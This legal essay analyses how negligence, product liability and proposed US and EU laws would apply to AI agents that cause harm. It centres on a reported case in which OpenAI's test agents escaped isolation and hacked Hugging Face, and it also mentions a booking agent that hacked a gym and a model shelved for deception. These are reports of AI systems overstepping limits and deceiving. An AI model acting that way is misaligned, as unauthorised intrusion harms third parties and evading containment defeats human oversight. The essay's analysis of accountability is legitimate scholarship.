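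At the end of September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over its agents' hack of Hugging Face (ABC News, 2026, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). LASST wants a court to stop the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST's central claim is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Negligence is narrower, because it requires carelessness by OpenAI itself. The natural claimant for damages would also be Hugging Face, as the company that was hacked, rather than LASST.

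### The duty to strangers

*Winter* freed publishers from any duty to check what they print. Under section 7 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm*, however, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care, and a court needs a special policy reason to make an exception. The duty does not depend on a contract. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held that a carmaker owed care to a driver hurt when a wheel collapsed, even though he had bought the car from a dealer.

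The developer of an agent that runs an infusion pump is much closer to Buick than to a publisher, because its software can injure a patient directly. A company that supplies only the underlying model may have done less to create the danger, but courts can usually account for that when they consider breach and causation.

Hugging Face faces a harder problem, because the intrusion physically injured no one. Under the economic loss rule, negligence law often gives no damages for financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant's person or property. The California Supreme Court applied the rule in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), after a months-long leak from a gas storage site drove thousands of residents from their homes and nearby businesses lost their customers. The court held that the gas company had no duty to protect those businesses from lost income. If a local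 bakery could sue, its flour supplier could too, and the court saw no sensible place to draw the line.

Whether Hugging Face gets past this rule depends on what the agents did to its data. If they altered or destroyed files, it could argue that they damaged its property, although courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property. If they only looked at or copied files, its losses would mostly be staff time, investigators' fees and perhaps lost business. Customers who could not use the platform for a while would have an even weaker claim. California allows some exceptions, such as when the defendant's work was meant to affect the claimant in particular, but OpenAI was not doing anything for Hugging Face.

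The rule's effect therefore depends on the kind of work an agent does. It does not block a claim by someone crushed by a robot arm, but a company may recover nothing when a rogue agent takes down its supplier's booking system, however careless the developer was.

### Breach and the Hand formula

The best-known test for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore, struck a tanker and sank. Judge Learned Hand wrote that whether the owner should have kept someone on board depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the loss if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

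**B < P × L**

Suppose an AI agent runs infusion pumps at 100 hospitals. Each hospital has a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of a serious overdose that a fixed upper limit on the dose would prevent, and each overdose causes $5 million of harm. The expected loss is 100 × 0.001 × $5 million, or $500,000 a year. If the limit costs $200,000 a year, the developer is negligent to leave it out. Suppose instead that the same model only recommends doses, and doctors catch nine in ten of its errors. The expected loss falls to $50,000 a year, which is less than the limit costs, so leaving it out is no longer negligent under the formula. The doctors' review was a safeguard the developer did not pay for, and a developer that removes it may have to pay for another.

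B, the burden of taking a precaution, includes both engineering costs and the benefits lost if the precaution makes the agent refuse useful work, even when those benefits would have gone to people other than the customer. Exact figures are seldom available in real cases, though, and courts usually ask juries whether the defendant took reasonable care rather than giving them a formula to apply.

The obvious precautions for OpenAI were stronger isolation, closer monitoring and someone ready to stop the test. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST alleges that the company knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards. If that is true, the burden of preventing further harm was little more than interrupting a test. If OpenAI had not noticed the agents' behavior, Hugging Face would have to show that a reasonable company would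 have paid for monitoring that could detect it.

Defendants often reply that they did what the rest of their industry does. Hand rejected that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had carried working radios and received weather reports. Few tug companies supplied radios, but Hand still held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Custom is still evidence of reasonable care, and it counts most heavily against a company that does less than its competitors.

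AI developers have few settled customs for testing agents, but they have started to write some down. At the White House on 29 September, industry executives signed a safety commitment that lists "layers of controls and audits", as Roll Call reported in *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). President Trump called it "morally binding", which implies nobody can enforce it directly. A claimant could still show it to a jury as a list of precautions the companies thought feasible.

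Legislation would provide a firmer standard, because in many states breaking a safety statute is negligence in itself if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of accident. One House bill would set security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*). Another would require developers to be able to shut a model down immediately (Nextgov/FCW, 2026, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*). Under a law like that, a developer that could not stop its own agents would have little basis for denying that it breached its duty of care.

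### Safety tests as evidence

Many developers publish the results of their safety tests in documents called system cards. Claimants can use these to show what a company knew about a risk before anyone was hurt, and a company that has reported a danger cannot credibly claim to have been unaware of it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of OpenAI, which reported in February 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one model had reached that point.

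Tests can also help the defendant, since a developer that looked hard for a fault and found none has good evidence of care. But Ramakrishnan worries that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, when society depends heavily on them to find those risks. Negligence law partly addresses this, because courts consider what a company should have known as well as what it knew, so failing to run an obvious test can itself be careless. But the claimant then has no results to show the jury and must prove what the test would have revealed.

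A later decision at OpenAI suggests how a standard of care might form. The company shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal, Reuters' source, reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Staying within those limits matters more than almost anything else for an agent with access to a drug pump or a company network. If another developer finds similar problems and releases its model anyway, an injured claimant can point out that a direct competitor tested for the same fault and shelved a release because of it.

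One company's decision does not establish an industry custom, and courts generally do not treat a firm's internal rules as the legal standard, partly because that would penalise firms for setting strict ones. Hugging Face could probably make little use of the episode against OpenAI, because federal and California rules of evidence generally prevent a claimant from using precautions a defendant took after an accident to prove earlier carelessness. A strict standard for release would also not have stopped models that escaped during testing. To address such escapes, developers need a standard for when they may run an agent internally and how well they must contain it.

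### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Developers often cannot predict exactly what an agent will do, but they can still be liable for negligence if the kind of harm it causes was foreseeable. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), a British case that American law students also read, Post Office workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and it exploded and burned him badly. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but the Post Office was liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children might play with them.

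The outcome then depends on how broadly a court describes the danger. A sensible description names the kind of act and the kind of victim, for example that an agent with hacking skills may enter someone else's computers, or that an agent that adjusts doses may give a patient too much. A description of the agent's exact steps is too narrow, while "the agent may do something harmful" is too broad because it would cover nearly any accident involving software.

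At that level Hugging Face has a good argument. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in an environment meant to be isolated, and one obvious reason to isolate such a test is that the agents might otherwise reach other people's computers. However, OpenAI called the intrusion "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*, and the lack of precedent is useful to a defendant.

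Later defendants will find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen such an incident. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the lawyer Elimu Kajunju says that only the first company to have one could claim not to have known that its agents might behave this way. He was discussing whether later intrusions would be "knowing" under the federal hacking law. His argument is shaky there, because expecting that an agent may someday break in is different from knowing that a particular agent is doing so now. It is much stronger in negligence, where the risk need only be reasonably predictable.

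### When a user's choice breaks the chain

Hugging Face would have to show that better precautions would probably have prevented the intrusion. That is manageable if the complaint is about isolation or monitoring, since engineers can trace what the agents did and find where a barrier would have stopped them. It is much harder if the complaint is about training, because nobody can be sure how a differently trained model would have behaved.

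The second half of causation is whether somebody else's decision makes it unfair to hold the defendant liable. For text, that decision usually comes after the output, when a reader chooses to follow the advice, whereas for an agent it comes before, when a user sets the task. The man in Australia asked his agent to get him a place in a fitness class, and the agent allegedly chose to do it by hacking. His request does not explain why the other customer lost a place, so it should not break the chain of causation between a careless developer and that customer.

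If a user orders an agent to attack someone, the developer may escape liability, because courts have often treated deliberate wrongdoing as a new cause that relieves an earlier defendant who was only careless. They make an exception if the wrongdoing was the risk that made the defendant's conduct careless, as when someone leaves a loaded gun with a person who has threatened to use it. Ramakrishnan likewise thinks developers may be negligent in entrusting highly dangerous models to people, even if nothing is wrong with the models. A developer would therefore have a weak defence if it ignored clear signs of an attack, but a strong one if a determined criminal got past its reasonable safeguards.

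If prompts for a nurse to approve each dose slow down the ward, a hospital might turn off the approval requirement. A developer that built the switch and knew busy hospitals would use it should have planned for that. If the hospital had to defeat a lock and ignore a clear warning, the developer can more reasonably argue that the hospital created the danger.

No outside user was involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI set the task, supplied the models and ran the environment. OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face's security was poor, since the agents exploited vulnerabilities there. But in California, a claimant's carelessness normally reduces the damages without defeating the claim.

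### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Most legal scholars who write about AI think negligence suits it badly and would prefer a stricter rule. Ramakrishnan disagrees because foundation models, which underlie today's chatbots and agents, are general-purpose. The same model can write an essay, control software or be stolen and misused, and a rule designed for one of those situations tends to miss the others. Negligence covers them all, including careless security and risky use inside the company. The Hugging Face case supports him on this point, because a rule limited to products companies sell might not apply to a test.

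He also argues that negligence properly accounts for benefits to outsiders. A model that finds security flaws protects many people who never pay for it, but a criminal can use the same capability. If the developer had to pay for every criminal use, it might withhold the capability from defenders too. Under negligence, the developer pays only if the release or the safeguards were unreasonable.

Ramakrishnan accepts that existing doctrine leaves a gap, which he calls the "remedial black hole". Suppose a developer carelessly releases a sales agent that defrauds a customer. A human seller would be liable for fraud, but software is not a legal person and the developer did not intend to deceive anyone. A negligence claim against the developer would fail because the loss is purely financial. Ramakrishnan proposes that developers should have a duty to take care not to release agents that do things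 that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm made a similar comparison at a Senate hearing on 30 September, Johnson reports. He said the accounts of the intrusion would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

This would help Hugging Face, because unauthorised access to computers is a crime when a person does it deliberately. A court would have to extend the duty from releasing agents to testing them, but that is a modest step, given that Ramakrishnan wants negligence to cover internal use. The developer would be liable only if it had been careless, and would not owe this duty to the thousands of firms that lose money after an agent accidentally misconfigures a server.

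A serious objection to negligence is that courts cannot judge training choices. A modern model is a huge array of numbers that no programmer wrote by hand, so a jury might have to decide whether a different mix of data or rewards would have made an agent safer, when the developer's own researchers disagree. Jurors who know an accident happened may also overestimate how predictable it was.

Claimants can often argue negligence without explaining how a model works. A jury can decide whether a company should have monitored its model more closely without understanding how the model learned to hack, just as it can decide whether a zoo's fences were adequate without understanding tigers. Courts use expert witnesses to help judge difficult technical choices in medicine, and some scholars want to hold AI developers to a similar professional standard. But the medical standard largely follows what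 other doctors do. Adopting it for AI now would let a handful of companies set their own standard before they have worked out what good practice is.

Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, such as doing something that would be a crime for a person, a jury could infer carelessness from that behaviour alone. The developer could then try to show that it had been careful, or in a stronger version would have to prove it. The claimant would not have to reconstruct the training, and the developer would have a reason to produce its records. The doctrine works best for flagrant acts such as hacking. Experts would still have to argue about whether a dose that is 20 per cent too high was a malfunction or a defensible medical judgement.

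Agents will cause some harm to third parties even when everyone takes reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework given this remaining risk. It is inadequate for compensating victims, because someone harmed by a careful developer's agent gets nothing. Negligence is easier to defend as a deterrent, but only if courts can tell which precautions were worth taking.

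### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is hard to apply to agents that hack on their own because it requires intent. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) describes the main terms in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to put in place reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring prosecutions.

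For developers this is essentially negligence written into hacking law. Roll Call, reporting before the announcement, described Hawley's plan as liability for "reckless design", which would be considerably harder to prove. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a company that never thought about the danger could escape liability under that standard but not under "should have known". OpenAI was testing its agents on cybersecurity, so it would have trouble denying that it knew they could hack. The argument would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable, and a jury would then weigh the cost of isolation and monitoring against the risk, much as Hand did with the barge.

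The bill could matter most for recovering financial losses. The existing Act lets some victims sue, and its definition of loss includes the cost of investigating an intrusion, restoring data and revenue lost while a service is down. Hugging Face might be unable to recover those losses in an ordinary negligence claim. However, the Act also rules out civil claims for the negligent design of software, and Congress would have to change or override that exclusion for the bill to work as described.

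The criminal half is harder to defend. American law seldom punishes people for carelessness alone, yet Murphy has suggested that executives could go to prison. Developers that could be prosecuted over dangers they should have known about would also have more reason to be guarded about what their tests find. The bill covers only hacking, so a patient injured by an agent running an infusion pump would still depend on state tort law. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act may apply more widely, since Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

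## Product defects and strict liability for systems that act

A person harmed by an AI agent whose developer took reasonable care cannot recover from the developer in negligence. To recover in product liability, that person must persuade a court that the agent is a product and prove that it was defective.

### Three kinds of defect

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* sorts defects into three kinds. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a soft-drink bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack in the glass. It has a design defect if the maker followed the design but the design was unreasonably dangerous. It has a warning defect if better instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

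Liability is strictest for manufacturing defects. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces this to the mid-twentieth century, when most product cases involved flaws such as a cracked bottle. The manufacturer could test for flaws and spread the cost of injuries across all its customers, while a victim had little hope of finding out what had gone wrong on the assembly line. Claimants later began to challenge designs and warnings, where the case for strict liability was weaker. Most courts now weigh a design's risks against its benefits and judge warnings by whether they were reasonable.

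### One bad action by a model that usually behaves well

Suppose an agent has made 100,000 dose changes on infusion pumps without trouble and then gives one patient ten times the right amount. The patient's lawyer would want to call this a manufacturing defect, because the developer meant the agent to stay within safe doses and may even have published a document describing how its models should behave. If a court agreed that the overdose departed from the intended design, the developer would be liable regardless of how careful it had been or whether a safer design existed.

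A trained model is a very large file of numbers, and every hospital runs the same file, so this copy of the model is no different from the others. Models usually generate their outputs partly at random, so the same situation might produce a correct dose on one run and an overdose on the next, but every copy carries that risk. An overdose rate of one in 100,000 therefore looks like the failure rate of a design.

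The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) contains an early ruling on whether software mistakes involving AI can be manufacturing defects. The plaintiffs, in a case about Tesla's Autopilot, suggested that they might be, and asked Judge Beth Bloom to leave the issue open because the technology was so new. She called the argument "specious". In Florida, a manufacturing defect is something that goes wrong in making a particular unit, and the plaintiffs had no evidence that this car's Autopilot differed from what Tesla intended.

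Faulty learned behaviour is better treated as a design defect than as a manufacturing defect. A model that disobeys its developer's written specification does depart from its intended design in the ordinary sense of the words, even if every copy does it, just as a whole batch of bottles can be cracked. But treating this as a manufacturing defect would make developers liable for harm caused by every gap between a model and its specification, and they could protect themselves by publishing vaguer specifications. A manufacturing claim would still suit a hospital that received a corrupted model file.

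The patient may not have to identify the flaw. Under section 3 of the Restatement, a court can infer that the product was defective if the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and other causes do not fully explain it. This inference, like the inference of carelessness that Ramakrishnan proposes for negligence, works best for flagrant errors such as a tenfold overdose.

### What consumers expect

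Courts use two tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or foreseeable way. This test works well for flagrant behaviour, such as a booking assistant hacking a gym's computer systems, because no ordinary consumer would expect it.

The consumer expectations test works badly for subtle errors, because ordinary people don't know what error rate to expect from software that adjusts the dose of a blood thinner. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court confined the test to cases where everyday experience lets people judge how safe a product should be. Publicity also changes what people expect. A company that advertises its agent as safer than a nurse raises the standard it has to meet. A long run of well-known failures could lower that standard,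 because people would come to expect unsafe agents.

### What would count as a safer design

The risk-utility test avoids that problem by comparing designs. Its most demanding form requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and that omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Sharkey notes that most courts weigh risks and benefits in some way, but few have adopted this strict requirement.

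For an agent, different training is usually the hardest alternative design to prove. The patient would have to show that other data or other rewards would have prevented the overdose without making the agent worse at everything else. The only really convincing way to show this is to train the other model, which could easily cost more than the claim is worth. Proof becomes practical if the developer had already built a safer version or a competitor sells one.

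A confirmation step, in which the agent asks a nurse to approve any large change in dose, is much easier to describe. The developer will reply that approvals delay treatment, and that a nurse who sees 200 prompts in a shift will soon approve them without reading them. If nurses do approve prompts unread, the confirmation step would not have saved the patient either, so the claimant needs evidence of how nurses respond to such prompts.

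Narrower permissions will often be the strongest alternative. An ordinary program placed between the model and the pump can refuse any rate above the patient's maximum. Engineers can test that program directly, and nobody has to explain why the model produced a particular rate. But someone must be able to state the limit in advance, and a dose that is safe for most patients may kill one whose kidneys are failing.

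### How strict is design liability?

A jury applying the risk-utility test to the dose limit in the Hand formula example would weigh the same cost against the same expected harm, so the claim would succeed or fail as it would in negligence. Although the jury judges the product in a defect claim and the company's conduct in a negligence claim, a design that is defective because a sensible alternative existed is nearly always one that a reasonable company would have rejected.

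Some differences do help claimants. A distributor that sold the agent can be liable even if it had no role in the design. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This shift in the burden of proof greatly helps claimants when the developer holds all the records.

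California also lets claimants suing in strict liability show the jury that the maker changed the design after the accident (*Ault v. International Harvester*, 1974), though it keeps this evidence out of negligence cases. Developers often patch software within days, so claimants will frequently have a safer version to point to. Federal courts exclude evidence of later design changes in both kinds of claim.

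### Updates after sale

US courts traditionally ask whether the defect existed when the product left the maker's control. This test suits a physical product, such as a bottle, much better than an AI agent, which may run on the developer's servers and never leave the developer's control.

If an update introduces the flaw, a court can treat the new version as a newly distributed product. The case is harder when the developer discovers an old flaw and leaves the agent running. Sharkey points out that makers have duties after sale, including a duty to warn of a substantial risk that they know or should know about. However, US law seldom requires a maker to recall or repair a product unless a regulator orders it. A developer that emailed every hospital about a dosing error might therefore have met its duty, even if it could have fixed the error remotely the same night. That rule made sense when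 a repair meant finding thousands of machines, but it is hard to defend for a hosted agent.

An agent may also change by learning from the hospital where it works. Its developer could then argue that the dangerous behaviour did not exist at the time of sale. The better answer is that the ability to change was part of the design, so the claimant can ask whether the developer should have limited it.

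Sharkey goes further, relying on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the Supreme Court held that companies that sold bare equipment could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. She suggests that the maker of an image generator might likewise have to act if it learns that people are fine-tuning it on child sexual abuse material. This stretches the case, because the Court was applying maritime law and limited the duty to products that required the dangerous part. The decision better fits an agent that can't do its job without access to a hospital's drug orders.

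### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The Autopilot case shows how a jury applies these rules to software that controls a machine. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on a rural road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot was steering, and it capped the car's speed at 45 miles per hour on that kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62, which overrode the cap but left the steering on. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

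The car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. The plaintiffs' expert, Mary Cummings, could not determine whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brake or the brake had failed independently, because the systems depended on one another in opaque ways. That uncertainty might have defeated a claim about how Tesla built its perception software.

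The plaintiffs' main theories did not depend on it. One was that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads where its manual told them not to. Cadillac's rival system, Super Cruise, already blocked use outside approved roads, and US crash investigators had recommended such limits to Tesla in 2017. Another was that Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive. In three months, the car had withdrawn Autopilot from McGee 23 times because he was not paying attention, events known as "strikeouts". He often got it back by pulling over, shifting into park and then back into drive. An expert proposed disabling the steering function for a week after three forced disengagements.

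Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, and McGee had admitted that he was responsible for watching the road. Bloom replied that an injury can have several causes. The plaintiffs had evidence that the design encouraged drivers to relax, and McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

Bloom also let the warning claim go to trial. The messages on the car's screen told drivers to pay attention but never mentioned injury or death, which made them instructions instead of warnings. The manual mentioned those dangers, but McGee had not read it, which would normally defeat the claim. She left the jury to decide whether Tesla was at fault for putting the manual in an electronic format that was hard to use. A claim for negligent misrepresentation failed because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla told them. This will be a common problem for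 third parties harmed by agents.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla owed 33 per cent of the total, about $42.6 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled. The victims were bystanders, which mattered because in most states a driver who was 67 per cent at fault would have collected nothing. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers.

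Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial (Electrek, *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash*, 2026). Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit. Business groups have joined it, opposing any duty to adopt features that are not yet standard in the industry (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). NetChoice, a technology trade group, also argues that the award rests on today's standards instead of those of 2019. This argument is unconvincing for limits on where Autopilot could run, since Cadillac already had such limits by then.

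The punitive award looks more vulnerable. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that, if the verdict survives, Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the award cut to no more than three times the compensatory damages. It is currently nearly five times Tesla's share of those damages.

The case is useful for thinking about agents because the plaintiffs proved a defect by challenging the limits around the software, without having to show that Tesla should have trained it differently. A hospital patient could make a similar argument about an agent that had access to pumps it was never tested on. The verdict is weaker evidence about liability when nobody is supervising, because so much of the trial was about a driver's predictable inattention.

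### The EU Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 will soon make it easier for European claimants to bring product liability claims. It replaces a 1985 law and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product whether it comes inside a device or over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

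Information is still not a product. In *Krone* (2021), the European counterpart of *Winter*, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not defective even though a reader suffered a reaction after following its advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours. Because a chatbot is a product but its advice is information, the ruling leaves some doubt about strict liability for bad advice, though not for an agent's actions, such as setting a pump.

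A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale, and a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for it, according to the directive's preamble. As long as a manufacturer keeps control of a product, such as by supplying updates, it can be liable for defects that arise after sale. It can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety. If a developer only emailed a hospital about the dosing error, an injured patient would therefore have a much better case in Germany than in most US states.

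The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but several rules make this easier:

- If the claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer withholds that evidence, if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
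- Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes it.

The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. This defence could become important for agents, but it depends on what anyone could have known, not just on what the company knew. The defence would be difficult to use if published research showed that similar agents sometimes hack other systems.

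The directive lets people claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data. They cannot claim for property or data used only for professional purposes, and companies cannot claim at all. If an agent opened the wrong valve, an injured worker and a neighbour with a damaged house could claim, but the factory owner could not claim for its wrecked machinery. Hugging Face could not claim for the cost of an intrusion either.

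Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement the directive in national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the country's 1989 Product Liability Act. A directive binds governments, so if a country misses the deadline, an injured person can't sue a developer under the directive itself. Courts there can only interpret the old national law to match the directive as far as its wording allows. National laws will still differ after they are updated, because countries may remove the scientific-knowledge defence for particular kinds of product.

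In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, such as those against a hospital that used an AI system carelessly. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. Claims for purely financial loss or discrimination therefore depend on each country's own fault rules, without the proposed rules on disclosure and presumption.

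### Abnormally dangerous activities

A stricter rule does not require a defect. Someone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting, is liable for the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. Under section 20 of the Restatement on physical harm, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a highly significant and foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

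Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities requires a risk that reasonable care cannot remove, and most agents would not meet that requirement. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car had leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago, and a railway company wanted the shipper to pay for the clean-up regardless of fault. Judge Richard Posner refused, because careful maintenance and handling could have prevented the leak and negligence law already gave people a reason to be careful. A fixed dose limit would likewise prevent the pump overdose. Strict liability makes more sense for a model that nobody knows how to contain. But a court might decide that running such a model was itself negligent, so strict liability would add most where an activity is worth doing and stays dangerous despite every precaution.

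Whether the activity is in common usage is a closer question. Many people use agents, but only a few companies train the most capable models, so much depends on which of these activities the court considers. The Restatement's example of electricity is unhelpful to claimants. Very few companies transmit electricity, but the commentary treats transmission as common because the wires run to nearly every building. A developer whose models are in most offices could argue the same. Given both obstacles, Calo seems right to predict that courts will not impose strict liability on their own.

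Legislatures can change the rule. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, wrote a model bill for US states called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. It would declare developing, training and releasing frontier models abnormally dangerous. A developer would be liable for any "catastrophic harm" its model caused, without proof of fault or defect, and could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. The institute argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that victims cannot prove defects when all the evidence is inside the developers' labs.

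The bill treats harm as catastrophic if at least 100 people die, 500 suffer substantial injuries, property damage exceeds $1 billion, or critical infrastructure is significantly disrupted. One fatal overdose would not qualify, but a hundred fatal overdoses in different hospitals would, because the bill adds up the deaths caused by a developer's models over twelve months. Oddly, the patients' families could have no claim under the Act after 99 deaths but a strict liability claim after the hundredth.

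Two other features limit how well the bill fits agents. It covers only developers that have carried out a training run above a set amount of computation, provisionally 10²⁶ operations, so it would not cover a company that built equally capable models with less. It also treats information and action alike. The institute gives the example of a model that helps someone develop a bioweapon. A claim based on what a model told a person would invite free-speech defences, which a claim over a power grid that a model disabled would mostly avoid.

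### Bills that keep the defect

The Future of Life Institute published a second bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, for harm on a smaller scale. It would define frontier models as products and keep each state's existing defect tests, but require courts to consider certain factors. These include whether a person directing the model could approve each action, or whether a person only supervising it could monitor it live. For a model working alone, courts would consider the limits set in advance and whether anyone could stop it.

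Under the bill's best clause, a control that people cannot realistically use would not protect a developer from a finding that its model was defective. This handles the case of the nurse with 200 approval prompts better than a simple requirement for human oversight would. The bill would also make developers keep test results and logs for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them.

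The leading attempt in Congress is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025. It would settle the argument over one bad action by defining a system's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", as well as the choice of training data, training and testing. The table compares it with the other rules.

| Rule | What the claimant must prove besides causation | Harm covered |
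|---|---|---|
| EU directive | A defect, with the help of presumptions | Injury to people; damage to property and data not used only for work |
| AI LEAD Act | A careless design and a safer alternative, careless warnings, a broken express warranty, or an unreasonably dangerous defect | Injury, property damage, financial and reputational loss, mental distress |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | A defect under state law, judged partly by controls, security and testing | Whatever state product law covers |
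| ARCH Act | No fault or defect | Catastrophes above the thresholds |

The AI LEAD Act would let claimants avoid its own requirements for design claims. Under section 101(a)(1), a claimant must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. This is harder to establish than ordinary negligence because section 101(b) also requires the claimant to prove a reasonable alternative design, unless the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". But section 101(a)(4) makes a developer liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous system even if the developer "exercised all possible care". Every sensible claimant would plead this claim too, because it doesn't require proof of an alternative design. Courts would then have to decide what makes a system unreasonably dangerous, and many would probably return to weighing its risks against those of a safer design.

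Section 101(b)(3) of the bill would do more to help claimants who can't look inside the model, by letting a court infer a defect from the kind of accident, as the Restatement does. Breaking an applicable safety rule would make the system defective as to the risks that rule addresses, while complying would count in the developer's favour but wouldn't guarantee that it wins. The bill also defines harm far more broadly than ordinary product law does, because it includes financial loss.

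Hugging Face might still be unable to sue under the bill. Its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but section 301 gives the right to sue only to individuals, groups of individuals and the federal and state attorneys general. Unless a court read "individual" to include companies, a business that lost money to a rogue agent would have no claim of its own under the bill. Like the ordinary rule, the bill judges a design at the time of "sale or distribution". A court could count each update as a new distribution, but nothing in the bill clearly requires a developer to fix a version that is already running.

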